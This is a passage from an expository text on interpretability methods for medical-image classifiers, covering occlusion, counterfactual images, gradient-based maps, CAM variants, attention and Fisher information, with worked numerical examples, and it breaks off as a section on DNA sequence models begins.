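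The software must drop the patch before the first layer, because after that layer the other patches' numbers contain information from it. Unlike the other fills, this requires access to the inside of the model. Jain and colleagues retrained convolutional networks with half of the patches masked at random, and the networks then changed their answers much less often. But a map of the retrained model doesn't explain the original one.

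Geiger and colleagues compared several of these choices on three kinds of medical image. They used integrated gradients, a method that adds up the effect of gradually changing the whole image from a reference picture to the real scan. The reference serves as the fill. Besides the usual references, they also tested healthy versions of each diseased scan, generated by an autoencoder and a diffusion model (both explained below). The table shows the share of each map that fell *outside* the experts' outline of the disease, so lower is better.

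| Reference picture | Manometry | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 85% | 92% | 65% |
| White | 88% | 90% | 84% |
| Blurred scan | 89% | 87% | 81% |
| Random noise | 92% | 94% | 82% |
| Healthy version, autoencoder | 72% | 88% | 61% |
| Healthy version, diffusion model | 75% | 85% | 60% |

The generated references did best overall, though on chest X-rays the plain blur was about as good. A black fill did better than blur on brain MRI but worse on chest X-rays. One likely reason is that much of a brain MRI is black background, and this method can't highlight a pixel that is the same in the scan and the reference.

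Geiger and colleagues describe the healthy references as giving more faithful maps. The figures in the table measure localization, however, and leave faithfulness open.

### Comparing with patches of the same size

A reader who can run the model can estimate how much of a drop in probability comes from the replacement pixels rather than from hiding the lesion. Suppose the model gives a chest X-ray a pneumonia probability of 0.90, and covering the lesion with a black patch lowers it by 0.30. The reader moves the same patch to 20 places without visible disease and runs the model each time. If the probability falls by 0.22 on average in those places, 0.08 of the 0.30 drop is specific to the lesion.

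The spread of the 20 results matters as much as their average. A fall of 0.30 for the lesion stands out if the 20 results all lie between 0.19 and 0.25, but not if they range from 0.05 to 0.38 and four of them are 0.30 or more.

The control patches need to be in positions similar to the lesion's, because a black square is a bigger change on the bright heart than on dark lung. The mirror position in the other lung is a good place to start. Someone who can read the film should check that no control patch covers a second lesion. The subtraction also assumes that the effects of the fill and the lost evidence add up, which is only roughly true. Repeating the calculation with logits shows whether the conclusion depends on that assumption.

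Two further checks are easy to run. One is to put the fill on films from healthy people. If a black square in a healthy lung raises the probability of pneumothorax from 0.03 to 0.25, the fill resembles the disease. The other is to repeat the test with a different fill, as the dark adaptation team did with black and with shuffled pixels. If a blur lowers the score by 0.11 over the lesion and by 0.02 elsewhere, the difference of 0.09 is close to the 0.08 from black squares, although the raw falls differ greatly.

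### Counterfactual images

Even with a perfect fill, a heat map shows only which region affected the score. A heat map for an enlarged heart colours the heart, but the reader can't tell whether its size, outline or brightness mattered. A counterfactual image can show this, because it presents the same patient's film with, for example, a smaller heart and a lower probability of enlargement. *GANterfactual* (Mertes, Huber and colleagues, 2022) argues that such images suit medicine especially well because the relevant information often lies in texture and structure.

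The aim is to find the smallest realistic change that moves the prediction to a chosen class. In symbols, the software looks for the image *x′* that minimises

loss(*f*(*x′*), *t*) + β · *d*(*x*, *x′*), with *x′* restricted to realistic images

The first term is small when the classifier's output for *x′* matches the target class *t*. The distance *d* measures how much *x′* differs from the original *x*, often as the square root of the summed squared pixel differences, and β sets the weight of that distance.

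The restriction to realistic images is essential. Without it, the smallest change that flips the output is usually adversarial, a faint, invisible pattern spread over the whole image. Suppose a 224 by 224 image has pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the logit changes with each pixel at a rate whose average magnitude is 0.05 per unit. If the software shifts each of the 50,176 pixels by only 0.001 in whichever direction lowers the logit, the logit falls by about 2.5. A pneumonia probability of 0.87 would drop to about 0.35 with no visible difference in the film.

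Three kinds of generator can keep the search among realistic images:

- An autoencoder has an encoder that compresses the image into a short list of numbers and a decoder that rebuilds the image from the list. The software changes the list instead of the pixels, and the decoder can draw only the kinds of picture it has learned.
- A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator against a second network that tries to distinguish its pictures from real ones. Developers add a training term that rewards the generator when the classifier returns the target class.
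- A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images in many small steps. The software adds some noise to the scan and then removes it while steering each step towards the target class, so that the disease disappears and most of the anatomy remains.

### A chest X-ray that changes gradually

Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, combined an autoencoder with three existing chest X-ray classifiers. The encoder *E* turned a film into a list *z* of 4,608 numbers. They then moved the list in the direction that changes the classifier's score fastest, and decoded it with *D*:

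*z*_λ = *z* + λ · ∂*f*(*D*(*z*))/∂*z*, and *x′*_λ = *D*(*z*_λ)

A positive λ exaggerates the finding and a negative λ removes it. The decoded images form a short animation when played in sequence. When the list was too long, the changes broke up into spots that didn't look like a change in disease, and when it was too short, small structures such as the ribs disappeared.

Two radiologists then judged 240 predictions, half of them wrong, covering six findings. They saw each film twice, once with three gradient maps and once with the animation and a map derived from it. On a five-point scale, the animation raised their confidence in correct predictions by an average of 0.15 points, a small but statistically significant increase. Their confidence in wrong predictions rose by 0.04 points, which could easily be chance. This is disappointing because a good explanation ought to make a radiologist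 *less* confident in a wrong answer, and Cohen and colleagues themselves raise the concern of overconfidence.

The animations did lead one radiologist to suspect that the model sometimes predicted pneumothorax because the film showed a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat that condition.

The autoencoder also lost some evidence. When Cohen and colleagues encoded and decoded films without any shift, the predicted probability fell by 0.12 on average for patients with the finding and by 0.04 for those without it. Their map compares the shifted images with the decoded film, not the original. Anything the autoencoder failed to reproduce is therefore missing from all of these images and can't appear on the map, however much the classifier depends on it.

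### Dermatologists audit five skin-lesion classifiers

*Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues) used counterfactual images to study classifiers as a whole. *Nature Biomedical Engineering* published it in 2023 as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*. The team studied five systems that distinguish melanoma from harmless lookalikes, including two smartphone apps. For each system, they trained one GAN-type generator on a collection of ordinary photographs and another on a collection of images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for the skin.

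From each original picture, the generator made one version that the classifier scored as benign and one that it scored as malignant. Comparing these versions with each other protects against a common error. If the generator smooths the skin in every image it produces, both versions are equally smooth, so the smoothing doesn't show up as a difference. Two dermatologists, who didn't know which version was which, worked through thousands of images and described the differences in their own words.

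Darker pigment in the lesion was the most common difference for all five classifiers, and it usually appeared in the malignant version, as a dermatologist would expect. But the dermatologists also recorded differences in the surrounding skin, such as hair, brown spots and an overall pink tint. DeGrave explained in *More than skin deep* (2024), a news article from the University of Washington's Allen School, that the pinkness could come from the lighting or the camera's colour balance.

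The team checked the pink tint without a generator by using a program to shift the colours of all 20,260 dermatoscope images, then running the classifiers again. One classifier, DeepDerm, scored pinker images as more benign, and another, Scanoma, scored them as more malignant, as the generated pairs had indicated. This is the most convincing part of the study, because it replaces a complicated generated change with a simple one that anyone can repeat. But few attributes can be tested this way. For example, no program could reliably add an irregular pigment network to a mole without changing anything else.

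The evidence is less direct for other attributes. How often the dermatologists noted a difference depends on how common the feature is, how well the generator draws it and how easily a person notices it, so the counts don't rank the features by their effect on the score. The team also excluded pairs with visible defects and pairs that didn't change the prediction.

In the ordinary photographs, darker surrounding skin was associated with malignant scores for all five classifiers, most strongly for one trained only on images of light skin. The generators changed skin tone and lighting together, so it is impossible to tell from the pictures which of the two mattered. DeGrave and colleagues consider both possibilities worrying, since cameras often reproduce dark skin less accurately.

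### Eyeliner, pale eyelids and other candidate signs

A counterfactual usually changes several things at once. In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) separated these changes with StylEx, a GAN whose internal settings each tend to control one visible attribute. Their software raised and lowered each setting in turn and kept those that changed the classifier's prediction most consistently. A panel of clinicians, engineers and social scientists then examined the pictures and suggested what each attribute was and why it might help the prediction.

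They applied this to eight prediction tasks on chest X-rays and photographs of the retina or the front of the eye. Doctors already knew several of the attributes. The cataract model responded to the spoke-shaped opacities of one type of cataract, and the model for abnormal chest X-rays responded to an enlarged heart. Other attributes pointed to faults in the data. Thicker eyeliner raised the predicted chance of low haemoglobin, probably because anaemia is common in women of reproductive age. The exposure of the chest film affected the prediction of abnormality, perhaps because sicker patients more often have portable X-rays. However, the paper calls the change overexposure in one passage and underexposure in another.

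A third group might be new signs of disease. Paler eyelid margins raised the predicted chance of poorly controlled blood sugar. The panel suggested that the paleness might reflect changes in the eyelid's oil glands, which are more often diseased in people with diabetes. This is a hypothesis, and Lang and colleagues say that their method doesn't establish causes.

They also found that a pale ring around the cornea, which becomes more common with age, lowered the predicted chance of high blood sugar, even though blood sugar tends to rise with age. The photographs came from a screening programme that refers its sickest patients elsewhere, and the panel suspected that the older people who remained were unusually healthy. If so, the picture correctly showed what affected the model, but a doctor who took it as a fact about diabetes would be wrong. In other cases the experts could see the change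 but couldn't say what it was.

### Diffusion models, and a method without a generator

Generated images have since become much more realistic. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* used a diffusion model, steered by a classifier, to produce counterfactual images of the retina. Ophthalmology experts could hardly tell them from real ones. This shows that the generator produces realistic retinas, but leaves open whether the visible change caused the shift in the classifier's score.

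Some methods turn the generated image back into a heat map by subtraction. *A latent diffusion approach to visual attribution in medical imaging* generates a normal counterpart of a diseased scan and colours the difference, and *Seeing What Shouldn't Be There* (2026) does something similar with a GAN for tuberculosis and brain tumours. But when Geiger and colleagues tried subtraction on chest X-rays with each of two generators, 97% of the difference lay outside the experts' outlines. The share was 85% to 88% when they used the same generated images as references for integrated gradients. The generators altered the whole picture slightly, and subtraction counts every alteration, including those with no effect on the classifier.

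Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) avoid generative models in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*. They argue that a generator is itself a black box, so nobody can tell whether a change reflects the classifier or the generator. Their program starts from a scan that the classifier calls healthy and finds the most similar scan that it calls diseased. In the diseased scan, it finds a minimal set of pixels that is enough on its own for the classifier to return "diseased". It then moves the pixel values inside a small rectangle of the healthy scan step by step towards the values of those pixels, and tries a larger rectangle if the prediction doesn't change.

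They tested this on 560 brain MRI slices and 277 skin images, and report that the results stayed closer to the original images than those of generative methods did. The user can also choose the rectangle's position and ask, for example, what would make the classifier recognise a tumour it missed.

The altered scan need not look like real disease. Kelly and colleagues accept this because they want to audit the classifier, not simulate an illness. If a small change that looks nothing like a tumour makes the classifier answer "tumour", the developer has learned something important. But the method still has the problem of choosing a fill. To find the minimal set of pixels, the program covers everything else with a fixed value, typically zero, and a rectangle of transplanted brightness values may itself be unlike the images the model was trained on.

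### When a convincing image misleads

A generator learns which features occur together in its training images, and it may change all of them when only one affects the classifier. In the earlier example, a hospital's portable machine prints PORTABLE on each film, and the classifier gave one patient's film a logit of 2.0, mostly because of that word. A generator trained on the same hospital's films might clear the pneumonia from the lung, make the heart slightly smaller and erase the word, since healthy patients' films tend to show a clear lung, a smaller heart and no such word. If the logit then falls to −1.1, a radiologist who compares the two films will notice the clear lung and conclude that the classifier had recognised pneumonia.

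Undoing the changes one at a time exposes the error. Restoring the pneumonia gives a logit of −1.0 and restoring the original heart leaves it at −1.1, but restoring the word raises it to 1.9. DeGrave and colleagues instead addressed the problem during training, modifying an earlier method so that the generator alters an attribute only when this moves the prediction in the intended direction.

A generator can also fail to show a feature the classifier relies on. If its training images contained no chest tubes, it can't draw one or remove one cleanly, and the classifier's dependence on tubes will stay hidden. StylEx needs large collections of standardised images. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that it can struggle with everyday skin photographs, where background, distance and lighting vary.

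A search guided by the classifier may find an adversarial change, especially if the generator can reproduce very fine detail. The two images then look the same to an expert, although their scores are far apart. Developers can check for this by running both images through a second, independently trained classifier, because a real change in the disease should usually change that classifier's score too. Geiger and colleagues' diffusion model avoids the problem by generating the healthy version without using the classifier. But the resulting healthy-looking image might not change the classifier's score, so the developer has to run the classifier on it before calling it a counterfactual.

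## Estimating sensitivity from gradients and internal activations

Occlusion makes a large change to the scan and needs a separate run for every region. A gradient map starts from a change too small to see. Suppose software brightens pixel *i* by a tiny amount ε, runs the model and divides the change in the logit by ε. As ε shrinks, the ratio settles on the rate at which the logit changes with that pixel:

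∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ = lim [*f*(*x* with pixel *i* raised by ε) − *f*(*x*)] / ε, as ε → 0

Measuring these rates by rerunning the model would take 50,177 runs for a 224 by 224 film, one for the original and one for each pixel. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes all of them with one forward and one backward pass. Each layer of the network does a simple calculation whose rate of change is easy to write down. The backward pass starts at the logit and multiplies the layers' rates together, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels.

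Simonyan and colleagues justified the map by comparing the network to a linear model, where the score is a weighted sum of the pixels and the size of a pixel's weight is its importance. A deep network isn't linear, but close to a particular image *x*₀ a linear formula approximates it:

*f*(*x*) ≈ *f*(*x*₀) + Σ (∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ) (*x*ᵢ − *x*₀ᵢ)

They coloured each pixel by how quickly the score changes with that pixel's brightness, ignoring the sign of the change. A bright spot on the map therefore marks a pixel that strongly affects the score, but doesn't show whether brightening that pixel in the image would raise or lower it.

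The same formula roughly predicts the effect of bigger changes. Turning a pixel black takes it from *x*ᵢ to 0, so the logit should fall by about *x*ᵢ × ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ, a product known as gradient times input. This estimate is exact for a linear model but can be far off for a neural network, because the gradient changes as the pixel darkens.

Gradient maps also tend to look like scattered dots. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, compare this pattern to white noise and say it keeps maps for different classes from being distinct in practice.

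The choice between probability and logit matters less for gradients than for occlusion. With a sigmoid, the gradient of the probability is *p*(1 − *p*) times the gradient of the logit. That factor is the same for every pixel, so it disappears when the software rescales the colours.

### When the gradient is zero

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate the main weakness of gradients with a function of one variable:

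*f*(*x*) = 1 − max(0, 1 − *x*)

Suppose a model's output depends on *x*, the amount of some sign of disease. The output rises from 0 at *x* = 0 to 1 at *x* = 1, then stays at 1. At *x* = 2 the gradient is 0, even though increasing *x* from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. This is called saturation. A gradient map would therefore leave the sign blank in the images that show the most of it.

The zero correctly describes the effect of a tiny change, and it misleads only a reader who wants to know whether the sign contributed to the prediction. Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients, the method behind the earlier comparison of reference pictures, to answer that question. It adds up the gradients along the path from the reference picture *x′*, also called the baseline, to the actual image *x*.

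The derivation needs only the chain rule. Mix the two pictures in the proportion α, so that the image is *x′* + α(*x* − *x′*). At α = 0 this is the baseline and at α = 1 it is the scan. As α grows, pixel *i* changes at the rate *x*ᵢ − *x′*ᵢ, so the output changes at the rate

d*f*/dα = Σ (*x*ᵢ − *x′*ᵢ) ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ

Integrating both sides from α = 0 to α = 1 gives *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x′*) on the left and a sum with one term per pixel on the right. That term is the pixel's integrated gradient:

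IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x′*ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x′* + α(*x* − *x′*))/∂*x*ᵢ dα

The terms add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x′*), a property called completeness. In the example, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The integral is 0.5, and multiplying it by the input's change of 2 gives 1, the full rise in the output.

Software replaces the integral with an average over a number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to come within 5% of the integral, and they advise developers to check that the terms add up to the difference in the score. For the toy function, for example, the sum should be 1, but with a gradient of 0 at the corner it is 0.90 with 20 evenly spaced steps and 0.993 with 300.

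### The baseline and the path

The result depends on the baseline, even with the same model and input. If the baseline in the example is 1 instead of 0, the output is already 1 at the start of the path, so the integrated gradient drops from the full output to 0.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero and no signal, such as a black image for photographs of objects. In medical images, black can itself be a sign of disease, so a black baseline has the same drawback as a black fill.

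They applied the method with a black baseline to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina. In their example, the edges of the lesions received positive values and the insides negative ones, which they took as a sign that the network focuses on the boundary. But if the lesions were dark, as small haemorrhages are, the network might simply be measuring how much darker each spot is than its surroundings. Starting from black, brightening the surroundings raises that contrast and brightening the spot lowers it. The map would then have a positive rim and a negative centre, even though the network responds to the whole spot.

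Completeness allows more than one way to divide the total. Suppose a model returns the smaller of two numbers, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives the first number all the credit, because it is the smaller one all along the straight path from baseline to input. Shapley's rule gives each number half, because neither raises the output without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective".

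They justified the straight path by arguing that no other single path treats interchangeable inputs equally. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they use other sets of requirements to identify the method uniquely. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that any path from the baseline to the image satisfies completeness, so two quite different maps can both pass the check on the total.

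SmoothGrad reduces the scattered dots by averaging the gradient maps of many copies of the image, each with different random noise added. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) tested a version with 100 copies and a noise variance of 0.1 in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. The average describes how the model responds around the image as well as at it, but it does little to correct saturation unless the noise moves the input onto the sloping part of the function. At *x* = 2 in the example, noise with this variance almost never moves the input below 1, so the average gradient is about 0.0008.

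### Class activation mapping

The methods so far follow the gradient all the way back to the pixels. Class activation mapping, or CAM, which *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) introduced, stops at the last convolutional layer. It works for networks that end in average pooling and one linear layer:

1. The last convolutional layer produces a set of feature maps. Write *A*ₖ(*u*, *v*) for the value of map *k* in row *u* and column *v* of a grid with *H* rows and *W* columns.
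2. Average pooling replaces each feature map with its mean, *a*ₖ = (1/*HW*) Σᵤᵥ *A*ₖ(*u*, *v*).
3. The linear layer computes the logit for a finding from these means, *z* = Σₖ *w*ₖ*a*ₖ + *b*, where *b* is a constant called the bias.
4. CAM applies the same weights to the feature maps *before* averaging, which gives a number for every cell of the grid: *M*(*u*, *v*) = Σₖ *w*ₖ*A*ₖ(*u*, *v*).

The map and the logit contain the same terms in a different order. Putting step 2 into step 3 and exchanging the two sums gives

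*z* − *b* = Σₖ *w*ₖ (1/*HW*) Σᵤᵥ *A*ₖ(*u*, *v*) = (1/*HW*) Σᵤᵥ *M*(*u*, *v*)

and therefore

Σᵤᵥ *M*(*u*, *v*) = *HW*(*z* − *b*)

We can check this on a grid of four cells, where the first feature map is (4, 0, 0, 0) with weight 2, the second is (0, 2, 2, 0) with weight −1, and the bias is 0.5. Both maps have a mean of 1, so the logit is 2 − 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. The CAM is (8, −2, −2, 0), which sums to 4. This equals the number of cells times the difference between the logit and the bias, 4 × (1.5 − 0.5).

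Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, conclude that the map isn't an independent measurement of the decision. Their convolutional network has a 10 by 10 grid. If a film has a logit of 1.9 and the bias is −0.1, the 100 cells must sum to 200, whether or not the patient has the disease. A radiologist who becomes more confident on seeing a strong map after a strong probability has counted the same evidence twice.

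The map adds the position of the evidence, which the logit doesn't contain. But you usually can't recover the total from the finished map, because the software sets negative cells to zero and rescales the rest.

CAM measures the logit's sensitivity to the features in a cell, rather than to the film itself. If every feature value in cell (*u*, *v*) became zero, the logit would fall by exactly *M*(*u*, *v*)/*HW*. But earlier layers have already combined values from an area wider than the patch of film beneath the cell, so something outside the patch can raise the cell's value. Covering the patch may therefore change the score by quite a different amount.

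### Grad-CAM and what averaging loses

Many networks don't end in average pooling. *Grad-CAM* (2016) extends the idea to a wide range of convolutional networks by using gradients in place of the final weights. The software computes how fast the logit changes with each cell of each feature map, then averages these rates over the grid to get one weight per map:

αₖ = (1/*HW*) Σᵤᵥ ∂*z*/∂*A*ₖ(*u*, *v*)

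It adds up the weighted feature maps and keeps the positive part:

*L*(*u*, *v*) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ*A*ₖ(*u*, *v*))

If a network ends in average pooling and a linear layer, ∂*z*/∂*A*ₖ(*u*, *v*) is *w*ₖ/*HW* in every cell. The average is therefore also *w*ₖ/*HW*, and Grad-CAM is the positive part of the CAM divided by *HW*. Chapagai and colleagues checked this on eight chest X-rays. After they multiplied Grad-CAM by *HW*, the two calculations differed by at most 0.000015, on maps whose highest value was 31.25.

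In other networks the rates can differ from cell to cell, and averaging discards those differences. Suppose a network has one feature map with values (2, 2, 0, 0), and a linear layer weights its cells by (5, −1, 0, 0). The first cell adds 10 to the logit and the second subtracts 2. Grad-CAM multiplies the map by the average weight, which is 1, and returns (2, 2, 0, 0). It colours the first two cells equally, even though the second lowered the logit for the finding.

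Draelos and Carin proposed HiResCAM to correct this. It multiplies each feature value by its own rate before adding up the feature maps:

*L*(*u*, *v*) = Σₖ *A*ₖ(*u*, *v*) × ∂*z*/∂*A*ₖ(*u*, *v*)

In the example this gives (10, −2, 0, 0), the actual contributions. Draelos and Carin prove that the HiResCAM map equals the terms of the logit whenever the network ends in a single linear layer and the map is computed at the last convolutional layer. The proof doesn't hold for networks that end in two or more fully connected layers. With average pooling before a single linear layer, HiResCAM, Grad-CAM and CAM give the same map. According to Draelos and Carin, ResNets and DenseNets normally end that way, so for many medical classifiers switching from Grad-CAM to HiResCAM doesn't change the map.

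In the other networks, the two methods can highlight different organs. For two lung findings on chest CT, Grad-CAM coloured the body wall and the heart, while HiResCAM, on the same model and scans, coloured the lungs. A reader who saw only the Grad-CAM maps might have rejected the model for relying on the wrong organ. The HiResCAM maps make more anatomical sense, but the reason to prefer HiResCAM is the proof.

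Draelos and Carin also report a table of distances between each map and the locations that the model used. HiResCAM's distance is zero in every row because they define those locations as the terms that HiResCAM computes. In a test on everyday photographs, Grad-CAM overlapped the outlines of objects slightly better than HiResCAM (31.8% against 29.1% for one network). People who compared 250 pairs of maps also found Grad-CAM's maps bigger, smoother and more focused on the object for most classes. Blurring the gradients seems to spread the colour over more of the object, which makes a map more convincing but less accurate about the model.

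### Attention maps

A vision transformer offers a picture that needs no gradient at all. It shows the weights with which a layer mixes information between patches:

output for patch *i* = Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ**v**ⱼ

The list of numbers **v**ⱼ is the information that patch *j* supplies. The network computes the attention weights *a*ᵢⱼ by comparing patch *i* with every patch *j*, and the weights are positive and sum to 1 over *j*. Many transformers have an extra item, the class token, which gathers information from the patches and is used to make the final prediction. An attention map usually colours each patch by the weight that the class token gives it.

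A large attention weight doesn't imply a large effect on the logit. If one patch has a weight of 0.9 and its information would add 0.1 to the logit at full weight, it contributes 0.09. If another has a weight of 0.1 and its information would add 5 at full weight, it contributes 0.5. The attention map shows the first patch nine times as bright as the second, although the second contributes more than five times as much.

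Even these products aren't sensitivities. Write *v*ⱼ for the amount that patch *j* would add to the logit at full weight. If the logit were simply Σⱼ *a*ⱼ*v*ⱼ, its rate of change with a pixel *x* would be

Σⱼ (*a*ⱼ ∂*v*ⱼ/∂*x* + *v*ⱼ ∂*a*ⱼ/∂*x*)

The second term arises because changing a patch also changes the weights, including those of the other patches. An attention map shows only the *a*ⱼ from this formula.

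A real transformer has many layers, several sets of attention weights in each layer, and connections that carry information past the attention step. Sundararajan and colleagues similarly noted that in an older kind of language network, looking only at attention ignores the other ways an input can affect the output. Attention weights also have no sign and aren't specific to a finding. A model that scores 14 findings from one class token has the same attention map for all of them, so the map can't explain why the model reported pneumonia but no enlarged heart.

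Software can also apply Grad-CAM to a transformer, but the derivation from average pooling no longer justifies it. Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest and compared the methods film by film. On their vision transformer, Grad-CAM agreed poorly with LIME and SHAP (rank correlations of 0.08 to 0.22), while LIME and SHAP agreed much better with each other (0.51 to 0.62). This is a reason not to rely on Grad-CAM alone for such a model, although the agreement between LIME and SHAP doesn't prove that they were right.

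### What a complete method cannot reveal

Completeness sounds like a guarantee of quality, since every bit of the score ends up somewhere on the map. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it comes at a price. Their theorem covers every method with two properties:

- A method is *complete* if its numbers add up to the difference between the model's output for the image and its average output for the baseline.
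- A method is *linear* if, whenever the model is a plain sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's number is the same as if its function stood alone.

Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. The theorem also assumes that the feature can vary within an interval around its current value, and that the baseline includes values outside that interval. Its second assumption is that the family of possible models is rich enough to include one with any chosen behaviour inside the interval and a piecewise linear continuation outside it. Neural networks of moderate size usually meet this second condition.

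A single pixel is enough for an example. Let its brightness be 0.5 and the baseline be black, or 0. Three models all return 0 for black and 1 for a brightness of 0.5, but they behave differently between 0.4 and 0.6:

| Model | Output at 0.4 | Output at 0.5 | Output at 0.6 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| B | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1 |
| C | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1 |

Completeness forces the attribution to be 1 − 0 = 1 in each case, so a developer gets the same number whether brightening the pixel would raise the score, lower it or leave it unchanged. If a model like B returned 1 for black, the attribution would be 0 despite the steep slope. Even when the image has more pixels, linearity and completeness together fix this pixel's attribution at 1 for a model that uses only this pixel.

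The theorem covers any rule that uses only a feature's attribution to decide between two local behaviours of the model, such as "flat" and "rising". For each behaviour, the rule has some chance of being right on the model where it does worst. These two chances add up to at most 1, which is no better than a coin toss. A positive value on such a map therefore doesn't establish that more of the feature would raise the score, nor does a zero establish that the model ignores the feature.

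The theorem concerns the worst case and doesn't show that trained networks behave like models A, B and C. It also doesn't apply to people who know more about the model, for example that it is nearly linear, or to the plain gradient, because it isn't complete. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient always distinguishes a flat model from a sloping one if the change is small enough.

They also ran experiments on trained networks, and in almost all of them SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing. On simple tabular data, gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better, but on images every method was about as good as guessing. The images were small pictures of digits, clothes and everyday objects, and each test concerned a single pixel. The result is weak evidence about a whole region of a radiograph, where the effect of a change may be much larger and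 easier to predict.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then testing the model directly. To find out whether a pixel matters, the developer draws random values for it within the range of interest, runs the model on each and looks for a change in the output. With enough runs, this works for any model whose output can't change faster than a known limit. The number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of pixels that vary independently. For a watermark of ten pixels, they estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect a 1% change in the output more than 90% of the time, without false alarms.

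Answering a narrower question takes much less computation. Checking whether erasing the word PORTABLE from a film lowers the logit, for example, requires only two runs of the model, one before and one after, and no attribution method.

### Fisher information

A gradient map gives each pixel its own number, but most real changes alter many pixels together. Sengupta and Anastasio (2026), in *Input-Dependent Fisher Information for Local Sensitivity Analysis of Medical Image Classifiers*, ask which faint pattern, added to the whole image, would change the predicted probabilities most. For each class *c* the software computes the gradient **g**_c of the logarithm of its probability *p*_c, and combines them in a matrix:

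*F* = Σ_c *p*_c **g**_c **g**_cᵀ

A small pattern **δ** shifts the predicted probabilities by about ½ **δ**ᵀ*F***δ** in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The patterns with the greatest effect are the leading eigenvectors of *F*.

For a 1,024 by 1,024 X-ray, *F* would have about a trillion entries. Sengupta and Anastasio instead use a small matrix with one row and one column per class, which has the same nonzero eigenvalues. Most of the computation is then finding one gradient per class. They split each image into the part that lies along the most sensitive patterns and the rest.

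With two classes, if *s* is the difference between the two logits, then *F* = *p*₁*p*₂ ∇*s* ∇*s*ᵀ, as they show, and the only sensitive pattern is the gradient of *s*. The sensitive part of the image is that gradient multiplied by a single number, so ranking its pixels by magnitude gives the same order as a plain gradient map of *s*. The method therefore adds something new only with three or more classes.

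The method was tested on OCT scans with three classes, on chest X-rays with and without an enlarged heart, and on simulated MRI slices with and without a faint artificial spot. In the simulated slices, where the right answer is known, a small network's sensitivity was concentrated near the spot. For the enlarged hearts, two networks of similar accuracy produced different sensitivity maps, one concentrated near the heart's borders and the other more spread out.

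The main test replaced 1% to 3% of the pixels with noise. For sensitivity maps, noise in the pixels ranked most sensitive harmed the classification more, relative to noise in those ranked least sensitive, than it did for DeepSHAP or any of five relatives of CAM. The test did not include a plain gradient map, which would have selected the same sensitive pixels on the two-class tasks, so the experiment mostly shows that pixel-level gradients predict the effect of pixel-level noise better than coarse maps do.

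When Sengupta and Anastasio added a small adversarial pattern to the image, the sensitive part changed more than any other map. For OCT and chest X-rays, its correlation with the original was close to zero. They expect this from a measure of local sensitivity and don't treat it as evidence of faithfulness. For a clinician, though, this means two images that look the same could have unrelated maps.

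The table compares these methods with occlusion. Access to "gradients" means the user can run the backward pass, which ordinary vendor products don't allow.

| Method | What it perturbs | Cost for one map | Access needed | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | One region of the image, by a large amount | 196 runs for 16-pixel patches side by side on a 224-pixel image | Output only | The fill can disturb the model, and lesions can stand in for each other |
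| Gradient map | Each pixel, by a vanishingly small amount | One forward and one backward pass | Gradients | Blank where the model is saturated, and noisy |
| SmoothGrad | The same, around many noisy copies | About 100 gradients | Gradients | Still blank if the noise doesn't reach a slope |
| Integrated gradients | The whole image, gradually, from a baseline | 20 to 300 gradients | Gradients | Depends on the baseline, and doesn't reveal the effect of a small change |
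| CAM | Each cell of the last feature maps, set to zero | One forward pass | Feature maps and final weights | Coarse, and only rearranges the score |
| Grad-CAM | Feature maps, with one average rate for each | One forward and a partial backward pass | Feature maps and their gradients | Can colour cells that counted against the finding |
| HiResCAM | Each cell of the feature maps, at its own rate | One forward and a partial backward pass | Feature maps and their gradients | Guarantee holds only for networks with one final linear layer |
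| Attention map | Nothing | One forward pass | Attention weights | Weights don't measure effects on the score |
| Fisher information | All pixels together, by a vanishingly small pattern | One gradient per class | Gradients | Purely local, and equivalent to a gradient map for two classes |

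## Changing one DNA letter at a time: the same test in genomics

Genomics researchers also test how a model's output responds to changes in its input, but their models take DNA sequences, where it is much easier to choose what to change. DNA is a chain of four chemical letters, A, C, G and T. Most of the human genome doesn't code for proteins, but parts of this noncoding DNA control when genes are active. These include promoters, which lie at the start of their genes, and enhancers, which can lie far away from theirs. Proteins attach to short patterns of letters, called motifs, in these regions and increase or decrease the gene's activity.

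A sequence model takes a stretch of DNA and predicts a laboratory measurement, such as how strongly a certain protein binds there or how active a gene is. Software codes each letter as four numbers, a single 1 and three 0s. A convolutional network then slides its filters along the sequence, as it would across a medical image.

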